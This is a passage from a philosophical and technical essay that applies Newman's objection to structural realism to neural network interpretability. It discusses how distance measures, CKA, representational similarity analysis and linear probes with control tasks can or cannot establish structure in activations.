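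Smithson admits that the claim about evidence is not structural, and says nobody can save a structuralism that forbids every non-structural claim. The repair also depends on the no miracles argument, which is controversial. Bas van Fraassen explains the success of current theories by saying that scientists discard unsuccessful ones. Other critics say nobody can infer truth from success without knowing how common true theories are.

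This repair weakens pure structuralism less than the other repairs do, at least for someone who already accepts the argument from success. But Fresnel's relations differ from arbitrary lists in that they help to cause the spot. The predicate N concerns our evidence for this, so a structuralist who relies on it still needs some idea of what it means for a relation to explain an observation.

The same is true of a small navigating network. Suppose a researcher assumes that its internal states form a ring, and correctly predicts its heading after an untested series of turns. The successful prediction is evidence for a ring that helps produce the headings, but not for an arbitrary ring defined on the network's weights, even though that ring also exists.

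### Relations known directly

In his letter to Newman, Russell answered the objection by relying on relations that people perceive and that also hold among things nobody perceives. The philosopher Holger Lyre gave a similar answer for brains in 2022. According to Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Lyre wanted to defend the claim that structures in the brain represent structures in the world. He argued that some relations in space and time carry over from the world to the brain, because the sense organs encode spatial changes and differences in time. People can therefore refer to these relations directly.

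Kleiner notes that this proposal concerns what an individual can know or represent, whereas he is concerned with structural claims made by scientists. A researcher may have no trouble referring to a relation in a network even if the network has no similar access to the world.

Lyre's argument extends only partly to networks. A language model receives words in order, so the relation "comes before" carries over from the text to its input, but it has no sense organ that encodes the direction from Paris to Berlin. If its activations contain a map, the model has built it from patterns in text, and someone would have to establish how the map relates to geography. A network that processes photographs is closer to Lyre's case, since neighbouring points in a scene usually produce neighbouring pixels.

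Both Russell and Lyre give up pure structuralism. They claim to know what certain relations are, not just the pattern they form, though everything else they know about the outside world could still be structural.

### Relations with a counterpart

Kleiner attributes Newman's problem to the usual reading of structural claims. On that reading, "experience has structure E" requires that the elements of E be properties of experience, such as the look of red, and that the relations in E exist. Newman's theorem guarantees that the relations exist. Kleiner adds the requirement that each relation have a counterpart in experience.

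Kleiner takes this idea from his earlier paper with Tim Ludwig, *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), which points out that the usual reading allows incompatible structures. A topology, for example, specifies which collections of points count as open regions. Any set of experiences has one topology in which every collection is open and others in which only a few are. On the usual reading, experience would have all of these structures at once, and we could establish this without examining any experience.

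Kleiner reaches his definition of a counterpart in three steps.

1. For each relation, there is a property that holds among other properties, as similarity holds between two shades of red. This is too weak, because the property might have nothing to do with the relation.
2. The property and the relation connect the same number of things. This is still too weak, because very different relations can each connect two things.
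3. The property behaves as the relation does when experience changes. If a change preserves the relation, the property remains, and if a change breaks the relation, the property disappears.

The third step uses automorphisms, which are relabellings of a structure's elements that preserve its relations. Eight relabellings of the compass directions preserve the ring. One moves every direction a step clockwise, so that the pair north–east becomes east–south, which is still adjacent on the ring and whose activation vectors are still √2 apart. Exchanging east and south does not preserve the ring, because it turns north–east into north–south, an opposite pair whose vectors are 2 apart. The same relabellings therefore preserve both nearness and the ring relation, so nearness is a counterpart of the compass ring.

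Automorphisms alone would not rule out "is farthest from", because the same 8 relabellings also preserve it. Kleiner's full definition implies that the counterpart must hold wherever the relation does. North and east are linked in the ring but are not farthest apart, so this requirement excludes "is farthest from".

The definition has trouble with structures that have no symmetry. If the distances between cities are all different, the only relabelling that preserves them leaves every city in place. The same is true of many other possible maps, so automorphisms can't be used to distinguish them. Kleiner suggests that better mathematics might solve this. He also suggests accepting that such relations are unfit for structural claims, since he takes a structure to be meaningful only so far as changes can probe it.

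The second suggestion would be hard to apply to neural networks because real maps are irregular. Even if the months lie roughly on a circle, the measured distances between their vectors are unlikely to be exactly equal. This difficulty arises only if a single relation has no symmetry, so a researcher could try to split a map into several simpler relations that are symmetric.

Chalmers holds that, because of Newman's problem, any attempt to construct the world from a basic vocabulary "needs something extra-logical in the base", and he favours naturalness for this role. Kleiner thinks his own result challenges this view because his definition names no relation and requires only that a suitable property exist.

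But Chalmers's point seems to survive. Applying the definition requires knowing what counts as a property of experience and which changes in experience are possible, and logic determines neither. The definition works for experience because felt similarity is more than a list of pairs. If every list of pairs counted as a property, Newman's construction would supply the counterpart as easily as the relation. Kleiner comes close to this view when he says that the naturalness repair may amount to his own with natural properties in place of experienced ones. He leaves open whether his proposal works outside the study of consciousness. His proposal weakens pure structuralism in the same way as Lewis's.

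Kleiner's main objection to naturalness is that it assumes the world has built-in mathematical relations, although mathematics may only be our way of describing it. This objection is weaker for neural networks because their activations are already numbers.

### What could be natural in a network

Nobody designed these repairs for neural networks, and applying them requires some idea of what makes a relation among activation vectors natural. The obvious candidates for natural relations are those based on single units (often called neurons), on directions in activation space, and on distances.

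In many layers, there is good reason to count relations based on units, because each unit applies its own rule to its own number, for instance by turning negative values into zero. Rotating the activation space before this step would usually change the result. But relations based on units depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two compass vectors are related when some unit gives both of them a positive value or both a negative one. In the original layer, no two of the four vectors are related. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, the relation forms a ring. If nothing in the network makes the original axes special, there is no more reason to take one result as the layer's structure than the other.

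Directions avoid this dependence on axes, but there are too many of them. In a layer with thousands of units, each of the 479,001,600 possible orders of the twelve month vectors occurs along some direction, unless one vector is a combination of the others. The claim that the months are in calendar order along some direction is then almost as empty as Newman's "some relation". A researcher could admit only directions found by a sparse autoencoder, but these often change from one training run to the next. Melia and Saatsi's worry about properties that later turn out not to be natural would therefore apply to them too.

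Straight-line distance avoids both problems. It stays the same under rotation, and it is one relation for the whole layer, so a researcher who chooses it in advance can't adjust it to fit the months. Twelve months can be arranged in millions of different rings, but joining each month to its two nearest neighbours can produce at most one of them. However, there are other ways to measure distance between activation vectors, and a relation isn't natural just because it is convenient to measure.

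A better reason to call a relation natural is that later parts of the network respond to it. This criterion comes closest to what Lewis wanted, because it depends on the network rather than the researcher's interests. But applying it requires causal knowledge, so it gives up pure structuralism. It may also pick out more than one relation. One later part of the network might use the compass ring to turn headings, while another only distinguishes east from the other directions, without using the ring. Both relations would be natural in the same layer, each for a different part of the network.

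## Distances between activations

A structural claim becomes testable when it names a relation, such as straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For example, even if links between nearest neighbours joined the twelve months in a single ring, the ring might not follow the calendar. If every ring were equally likely, the chance that it did would be only about 1 in 20 million. Researchers call the pattern of distances or angles among activation vectors a network's representational geometry.

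But which vectors are close together depends on the distance measure, so someone who reports the geometry of a layer still has to say why one measure counts and the others do not.

### The stretched compass

Distances between activations can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the compass layer passes its two numbers straight to the next layer. An engineer multiplies the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 3, so the layer now gives (0, 1) for north, (3, 0) for east, (0, −1) for south and (−3, 0) for west. The engineer also divides the next layer's weights on that unit by 3. The next layer then computes what it did before, so the network's outputs don't change. A change like this, which alters weights and activations but not input-output behaviour, is called a reparameterisation.

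The distance from north to east was √2, or about 1.41. It is now √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16. The distance from north to south is still 2, so north and south are now each other's nearest neighbours. East and west are no longer the nearest neighbour of any point. The relation "is a nearest neighbour of" has six ordered pairs instead of eight and does not form a ring. The two networks have the same outputs, but a researcher who looked at nearest neighbours would find a ring in only one of them.

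Some of the geometry doesn't depend on scale. South's vector is still the negative of north's, and a path around the origin still passes the four points in compass order. A researcher could define the ring by this order instead of by nearness, and the claim would hold after any stretch. But this definition works only because the layer has two dimensions. In a layer with thousands of units, the month vectors will usually be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any order of the months, there is then a plane in which the vectors appear in that order around the origin, just as there is a direction along which they do. The researcher therefore needs a reason to prefer one plane. The usual choice is the plane in which the vectors vary most, but stretching the space can change which plane that is.

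### Which changes a network allows

How freely distances can change depends on what happens between one layer and the next. If a layer's activations go straight into the next layer's weighted sums, they can undergo any invertible linear change, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that the next layer's weights can undo. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the activations as a table X with one row per input, and the next layer's weights as a table W. If A is the invertible linear change, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, because XA · A⁻¹W = XW.

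This freedom is complete in some parts of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Two of its weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices produce the same output.

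Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit in many of their layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying a number by 3 before this step has the same effect as multiplying it by 3 afterwards, so ReLU still allows the stretched compass. It does not allow most rotations, because a rotation mixes the numbers of different units before ReLU acts on them. Softplus, a smoother function given by log(1 + eᵗ), rules out the stretch as well. At *t* = 0 it gives 0.69 whether or not the engineer has multiplied *t* by 3, so dividing by 3 afterwards to undo the stretch would give 0.23 instead of 0.69.

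Many language models normalise each vector, which roughly means dividing it by its length, before passing it to the next layer. Rotations and reflections don't affect length, so the next layer can undo them, but it cannot always undo a stretch. Suppose the compass network also accepts north-east and gives it the vector (0.71, 0.71). The stretch moves this vector to (2.12, 0.71), and normalisation then shortens it to (0.95, 0.32). Normalisation also returns the vectors for the four main points to their original positions. A linear correction in the next layer would have to leave those four in place, so it could not move north-east back.

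Before such a step, the only linear changes that leave behaviour alone are rotations, reflections and scaling everything by the same factor. None of these affects which vectors are nearest, so straight-line distance is arguably the right measure there. But normalisation layers usually then multiply each unit by a learned factor, and the next layer can compensate for any change in these factors. Distances measured after the multiplication can therefore be stretched without changing behaviour, as in the compass example.

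### Ignoring every linear change

One response to the stretched compass is to use only measurements that no invertible linear change can affect. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this can leave nothing to measure. Their theorem concerns measures of similarity between two layers:

> Let X and Y be tables of activations with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each of *p* units. Let *s* be a similarity measure such that *s*(X, Z) = *s*(XA, Z) for every Z and every invertible matrix A. If X and Y both have rank *n*, then *s*(X, Z) = *s*(Y, Z).

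A table has rank *n* when its *n* rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as inputs.

1. Since the rows of X are independent, we can add *p* − *n* further rows to make a square table X′ that has an inverse. We can do the same for Y to make Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This A is invertible and X′A = Y′. Reading off the first *n* rows gives XA = Y.
3. So *s*(Y, Z) = *s*(XA, Z) = *s*(X, Z).

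Every full-rank layer therefore gets the same score, whatever the network has learned.

Whitening rescales the activation space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which cancels any earlier stretch. Whitening the original compass layer and the stretched one gives the same square, so the ring returns. But if the layer also has a third unit, which gives 10 for east and west and 0 for north and south, whitening puts all four vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They are then equally far apart, and there is no ring. Twelve independent month vectors likewise end up equally far apart. A researcher who commits to whitened distance therefore needs many more inputs than dimensions.

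Kornblith and colleagues do not mention Newman, but their proof resembles his. Newman pairs the members of two sets and uses the pairing to copy a relation from one set to the other. Kornblith and colleagues use a linear map to pair the rows of two tables and turn one arrangement into the other. The only information left is the number of members in Newman's case and the number of inputs in theirs. The resemblance is limited because Newman's relations can be any list of pairs, while a linear map has to treat the whole space consistently. With 100,000 inputs and 4,000 units, most of the vectors are weighted sums of others, and every linear change preserves those dependencies. A study of the twelve months has too few inputs to guarantee such dependencies. The theorem also goes further than Newman's in one respect, because it applies even when the researcher knows which input produced each row.

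Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Their reasons have more to do with training than behaviour. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps that reduce error. In simple cases it learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so stretching the data in one direction changes what it learns, but rotating the data does not. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of greatest variation, and so similar distances between inputs.

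*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also mentions that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales units, is an invertible linear change that alters a network's behaviour. This only weakly supports keeping scale, because the disputed changes are those that a later layer undoes.

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues propose is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each unit's average, its most common form is

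CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It compares the similarities among inputs in one layer with those in another, and runs from 0 to 1. For the original and stretched compass layers it gives about 0.78, although the two networks behave identically.

To test it, they trained ten image networks from different starting points and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in the other networks. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores all invertible linear changes, succeeded 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. In transformers, the result depended on where they measured the activations. Canonical correlation succeeded 95.3% of the time at one point, compared with 86.0% for CKA, and 87.8% at another, compared with 95.6% for CKA.

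This evidence suggests that ordinary training gives scale some meaning, at least in image networks. Someone who uses straight-line distance for this reason relies on a fact about how networks are produced. An engineer made the stretched compass by hand, and training might seldom produce it. In that case, the distances would be informative about trained networks in general, even though a network's behaviour does not determine them.

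### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare the directions of activation vectors and ignore their lengths. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Stretching the compass along its first axis doesn't affect the cosines among the four points, because north stays perpendicular to east and opposite to south. But if the engineer stretches the space by a factor of 3 along the line from south-west to north-east, the cosine between north and east rises from 0 to 0.8 and the cosine between north and west falls from 0 to −0.8, so the four points form two close pairs. The next layer can undo this stretch as easily as the first.

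*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives an extreme case, using linear models that recommend items to users. A table X records which users chose which items, and the model predicts XABᵀ. The rows of B are vectors for the items, and the rows of XA are vectors for the users. If D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ rescales each dimension of the item vectors but leaves ABᵀ, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

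Steck and colleagues show that the penalty on large numbers usually included in training doesn't determine D if it applies to the product ABᵀ. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the vectors of any two different items perpendicular. Each item is then similar only to itself, but the model's recommendations don't change. In a simulation with 20,000 users, 1,000 items in five clusters and vectors of 50 dimensions, three less extreme choices of D gave very different similarities between items.

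Penalizing the user and item vectors separately does determine D, which makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Anyone who relies on them assumes that a penalty engineers add for other reasons happens to scale the dimensions correctly. Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosines directly, or computing cosines from the predictions XABᵀ instead of the learned vectors. They proved their results only for linear models but expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

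### What a model's predictions determine

Mathematicians can say fairly exactly how much a language model's behaviour fixes the geometry of its last layer. The model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector f(*x*). It also has a vector g(*y*) for each token *y*, which is a word or part of a word. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(f(*x*) · g(*y*)), so the model's predictions depend only on the dot products of text vectors and token vectors.

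In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask what two models must have in common if they give the same probabilities for every text. The simplest case assumes that the models' vectors have the same number of dimensions and that, in at least one model, both the text vectors and the differences between token vectors span the whole space. Then there is an invertible matrix M such that f(*x*) = M f̃(*x*) for every text *x*, where f and f̃ give the first and second models' text vectors. A compensating transformation based on the inverse of M relates the token vectors. If the spanning condition fails, the linear relation holds only for the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

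The predictions therefore fix the properties that an invertible linear change preserves, which include parallelism but not straight-line distance. For example, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that this amounts to a fact about behaviour, namely that in every context the logarithm of the odds of "easy" against "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the odds of "lucky" against "luckiest". When the vectors span the whole space, every model with the same predictions has the same parallels. Otherwise the differences need to be parallel only in the part of the space that affects the predictions.

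Linear probes do better than nearest neighbours by this standard. If a weighted sum of one model's activations gives a city's latitude, and an invertible matrix relates those activations to another model's, then some weighted sum of the other model's activations does too. A map like the one Gurnee and Tegmark found could therefore survive a change that destroys a ring of nearest neighbours. But these results cover only the last layer, and the linear relation can be exact only if the two models' predictions match exactly.

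If two models' predictions are only nearly equal, even the linear relation between their representations can disappear. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing pairs of models. In each pair, the text vectors form clusters, one for each likely answer, and the second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models more confident. As the length rises from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the two sets of text vectors, after the best linear matching, stays at about 0.001. A confident model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, so which other clusters are nearby has little effect on its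 predictions.

Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the final vectors only two dimensions so that they could plot them. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one network, and between the automobile and horse clusters in another. The networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between their vectors was only 0.55. The divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal. The experiment therefore shows that networks with similar performance can differ in which clusters are neighbours. The evidence for the stronger result, about networks with nearly equal outputs, comes from the constructed models.

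Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter way to compare outputs, which uses the logarithms of small probabilities as well as large ones. If two models are close enough by this measure, their vectors must be similar up to a linear transformation. Anyone who wants predictions to determine geometry in this way has to count differences between the probabilities of very unlikely answers, even if those differences would rarely affect what the model does. Extending the analysis to earlier layers, where researchers usually look for rings and maps, remains an open problem.

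### When geometry and computation come apart

A network's later layers can also ignore part of an activation vector. Suppose the compass layer has the third unit that gives 10 for east and west, but no later layer uses that unit. The first two units still hold the original ring, and the network behaves as before. But north is now about 10.1 from east and only 2 from south, so each direction's nearest neighbour is its opposite. CKA between this layer and the original is about 0.03, close to the minimum of 0.

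This is a special case of a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take a copy of a layer's activations and move some of the vectors a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that depends on the proportion of vectors that stay put, how far their average lies from the centre, and how many directions the original activations vary in. In the compass example, north and south stay put and their average is at the centre, so the limit is zero. The movement doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

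Moving a single vector can be enough. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is then about 0.0001, and Davari and colleagues expect the other two to be too small in practice to make up for it. They also prove that moving vectors can lower CKA while the same flat boundary still separates two classes of input by the same margin. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that they then changed the activations of several layers to reach CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the networks did.

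Davari and colleagues set out to make CKA misleading, but the measure can also mislead when nobody intends it to. They cite earlier work on ordinary large networks, in which a few dominant inputs had produced the high CKA scores between later layers. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, also describe an unintended mismatch. In experiments they discuss, a small network learned to report two features of a list of binary inputs. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs gives the answer, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step treated them in the same way.

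In the layer just before that step, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations, and the hard feature for about 5%. The average squared distance between the activations for different inputs is proportional to the total variation, so distances mostly reflect the easy feature. A plot of the activations along the directions of greatest variation shows clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one. Comparing distances across networks is misleading too. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, while networks that had learned only the hard one did not look especially similar to each other, although they computed the same thing.

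Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second reason is that a nonlinear feature can take several forms that no linear map relates to each other. For instance, two networks can both compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on but draw their intermediate boundaries in different places.

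Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step of the calculation has an exact counterpart in the encrypted numbers, but someone who plotted those numbers would see no sign of the calculation. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that limits on efficient computation may lead real networks to use simpler arrangements. They also stress that the easy feature, which dominates the distances between activations, does affect the network's behaviour.

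So a ring among nearest neighbours could reflect a feature that varies a lot but matters little, and nearest neighbours could miss a ring that matters because it accounts for only 5% of the variation. A different distance formula won't necessarily help. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity, and point out that giving every direction equal weight would exaggerate noise. In their small network, only two dimensions of the last layer affect the output.

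### Hard tasks and fixed units

Some researchers think that demanding tasks leave much less freedom than these examples suggest. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study pairs of networks whose activations match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). They assume that the match holds both before and after a nonlinear step, and that the task uses that step in every unit. For ReLU, this means that each unit's input is positive in some cases and negative in others, and that the next layer uses its output. They prove that the individual units must then match one to one. ReLU has a kink where a unit's input is zero, and a map that mixed the units would put the kinks in the wrong places.

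In a second group of theorems, a match at the last layer alone implies matches at all the earlier layers. These theorems apply to networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with as few nonlinear units as the task allows. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for hard tasks, the choice of similarity measure matters much less than it seems to.

That conclusion is too strong for distances. In a ReLU network, matching units can still differ by a constant factor, and this rescaling is what stretches the compass. In a softplus network, matching units have to agree exactly, so the distances agree too, provided that every unit has one partner and neither network contains duplicates. Whether straight-line distance is well defined can therefore depend on the network's nonlinear function. It is also unclear how often the condition about spare units holds. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the opposite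 observation, that many of a trained network's parameters play no part in what it computes.

### Distances based on effects

If the problem is that distances can change without affecting behaviour, one solution is to define distance by its effects on behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) takes a step in this direction by judging similarity measures on how well they track differences in what networks can do. Other researchers define the distance itself in terms of these effects.

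The best-known proposal for language models is the causal inner product of Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues require the directions for two concepts to be perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. This requirement and a further statistical assumption narrow the choice to a family of inner products, from which they adopt a simple one. For differences *u* and *v* between token vectors, the product is *u*ᵀC⁻¹*v*, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

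The changes that leave predictions alone do not affect this rule. If a matrix A changes each token vector g to Ag, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and the product becomes (A*u*)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(A*v*) = *u*ᵀC⁻¹*v*. The rule is a form of whitening, but Kornblith's theorem does not make it trivial, because a model such as GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, according to Nielsen and colleagues, and far fewer dimensions.

The corresponding distance between two texts is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the differences between the scores f(*x*) · g(*y*) that the two texts give each token. Suppose the compass layer is a network's last layer, and the network scores four possible answers with vectors equal to the layer's four original activation vectors. North gives the answers north, east, south and west the scores 1, 0, −1 and 0, and east gives them 0, 1, 0 and −1. The differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1,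 so the distance between north and east is 1. The distance between north and south is about 1.41. Stretching the layer and compensating in the answer vectors doesn't change any score, so it preserves these distances and the ring.

Using this distance requires several assumptions that aren't about geometry. It gives every token equal weight, so a rare symbol counts as much as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give different distances that are also unchanged by every reparameterisation. The original argument for the rule also relies on judgements about which concepts can vary independently, which come from knowledge of language. The rule applies most directly to the last layer, where the model uses the token vectors.

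For earlier layers, the natural standard is what the following layers do with an activation. Bushnaq and colleagues propose coordinates that reflect both how activations vary and how strongly later parts of the network respond to them. Certain reparameterisations do not change these coordinates. A more recent example, *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026), studies how image networks represent hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel. As the hue of an object turns through a full circle, its activation vector traces a closed path, and the two slowest waves account for 84–88% of the variation along it. Much of this pattern comes from the images and the network's design. By one measure, it was stronger in an untrained network (0.976) than in a trained one (0.868).

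Sun then looked for operations on the activations with the same effect as changing an object's hue. On a geometric score, a random rotation could score better than an operation fitted to the data, even though the rotation destroyed the network's later behaviour. Sun therefore also measures errors by how much they affect the part of the network that takes the activations as input, so errors that don't affect that part count as zero.

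The idle third unit in the compass layer has no effect on distances measured this way, but the distances now depend on which later part of the network uses the activations. If the output of the later layers depends only on whether the first number is greater than zero, then north, south and west are at distance zero from each other, and even the original layer has no ring. If the later layers rotate the heading, all four points remain at nonzero distances from each other. Anyone using this kind of distance has to specify the later part of the network as well as the layer, and decide which differences in that part's output count as large.

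The choice of reader also limits what the distance can show about how a network works internally. If the reader is everything up to the final output, two networks with the same outputs have the same distances, even if one rotates a ring and the other looks up each heading in a stored list. Using the next layer as the reader can distinguish these two networks, but the distance then again counts differences that have no effect later in the network.

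## Labelling activations by their inputs

Newman's construction depends on the freedom to choose any one-to-one matching between two sets and copy a relation across it. Specifying a distance fixes the relation, and labelling activations by their inputs fixes the matching. The vector for north is the one the network produces when its input is north, so a researcher can't pair it with east to get a better fit.

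With both choices fixed, a structural claim can fail. In the reversed compass layer, where north and east swap vectors, nearest neighbours still form a ring, and we can tell that it runs in the wrong order only by checking the labels.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists have a standard method for comparing labelled arrangements. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in 2008 under the name representational similarity analysis. For two systems, it works like this:

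1. Give both systems the same *n* inputs.
2. In each system, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs. This gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances per system.
3. List the pairs in the same order for both systems and calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without directly comparing a response in one with a response in the other, so the systems can have different numbers of units, and one can be a brain. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe it as a search for a second-order isomorphism, a match between two patterns of similarity.

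The labels matter in the last step. The original compass layer and the reversed one have the same six distances, four of about 1.41 and two of 2. In the original, the two long distances are north–south and east–west. In the reversed layer they are north–west and east–south, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of −0.5.

Of the 24 ways to label the original four points, 8 give a correlation of 1 with the correct labelling and the other 16 give −0.5. A random labelling would get a perfect score a third of the time, so a perfect score on four inputs is weak evidence. With the twelve months as inputs, a perfect score by chance is much less likely.

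### An older dispute about activation spaces

Comparing distances instead of positions also answers an objection from philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that what a state represents depends on its position in activation space. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that a position makes sense only relative to a set of axes, and two brains don't share axes. To say that two people's states have the same position, Churchland would first have to match one person's axes to the other's. The obvious way is to match axes that represent the same thing, but sameness of representation is what he was trying to explain.

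Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 with a procedure much like representational similarity analysis. They trained networks on the same categorisation task, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units. The distances among hidden activations were similar across networks, and the comparison did not require matching the networks' axes.

Laakso and Cottrell's reply solves the problem of axes, but it relies on labels, because they had to know which inputs produced which states. This is acceptable for testing whether two networks treat the same inputs alike. But the reply doesn't answer Fodor and Lepore's further point that similar arrangements can mean different things. A network that arranges the four seasons in the same square as the compass points can get a correlation of 1 with the compass layer. Dujmović and colleagues think that many of Fodor and Lepore's objections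 also apply to representational similarity analysis.

### Fitting a probe to arbitrary labels

Labelling activations by their inputs achieves little if a claim leaves something else free to vary, as claims based on probes often do. A linear probe that sorts inputs into two groups calculates a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and assigns each input to a group by the sign of the result. The researcher chooses the weights to fit the group labels.

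In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the sortings that a probe like this can achieve. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d*)],

out of 2ⁿ possible sortings, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane.

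If the space has at least *n* − 1 dimensions, the probe can achieve every sorting. With exactly *n* − 1 dimensions, it has *n* adjustable numbers: *n* − 1 weights and one constant. Requiring an output of +1 for the first group and −1 for the second gives *n* equations, which have a solution whatever the groups are.

The compass layer has four points in two dimensions, so a probe can achieve 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 sortings. It cannot separate north and south from east and west, which accounts for the other two sortings because either pair can be the positive group. Adding the third unit described earlier, which gives 10 for east and west and 0 for the others, makes all 16 possible.

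A probe on a layer with 4,000 units can therefore separate any 4,001 inputs in general position into any two groups, including groups chosen by tossing a coin. For 8,002 such inputs, it can produce half of all possible divisions into two groups. Cover's result has a consequence similar to Newman's. "Some weighted sum of the activations separates these inputs" is true of every grouping if there are few enough inputs, just as "some relation forms a ring" is true of any four things.

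The usual remedy is to test the probe on inputs it was not fitted to. If the groups came from coin tosses, the probe has no basis for sorting new inputs and will do no better than chance. But test inputs often repeat parts of the training inputs. In a test of whether activations encode parts of speech, for example, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could memorise each word's usual part of speech.

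*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from such memorising. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can then do well on new sentences only by recognising words and remembering their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

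Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

Critics have questioned what control tasks control for. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must keep one label throughout a control task. The best strategy in a control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words, which makes the task a poor imitation of the real one. The paper instead proposes control functions, which change the activations rather than the labels, and measures how much more the original activations reveal about a word than a simpler representation of the same word does.

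*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its probe, which gets answers by prompting the language model itself, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Activations contain information about which word the model is reading, and in a control task the word determines the label. This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's assumption that activations can't contain random labels and that any success on them must therefore come from the probe.

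No single method has replaced control tasks. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline, and researchers now adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position. The average difference was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance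 and 1 is perfect.

### Do networks converge on one geometry?

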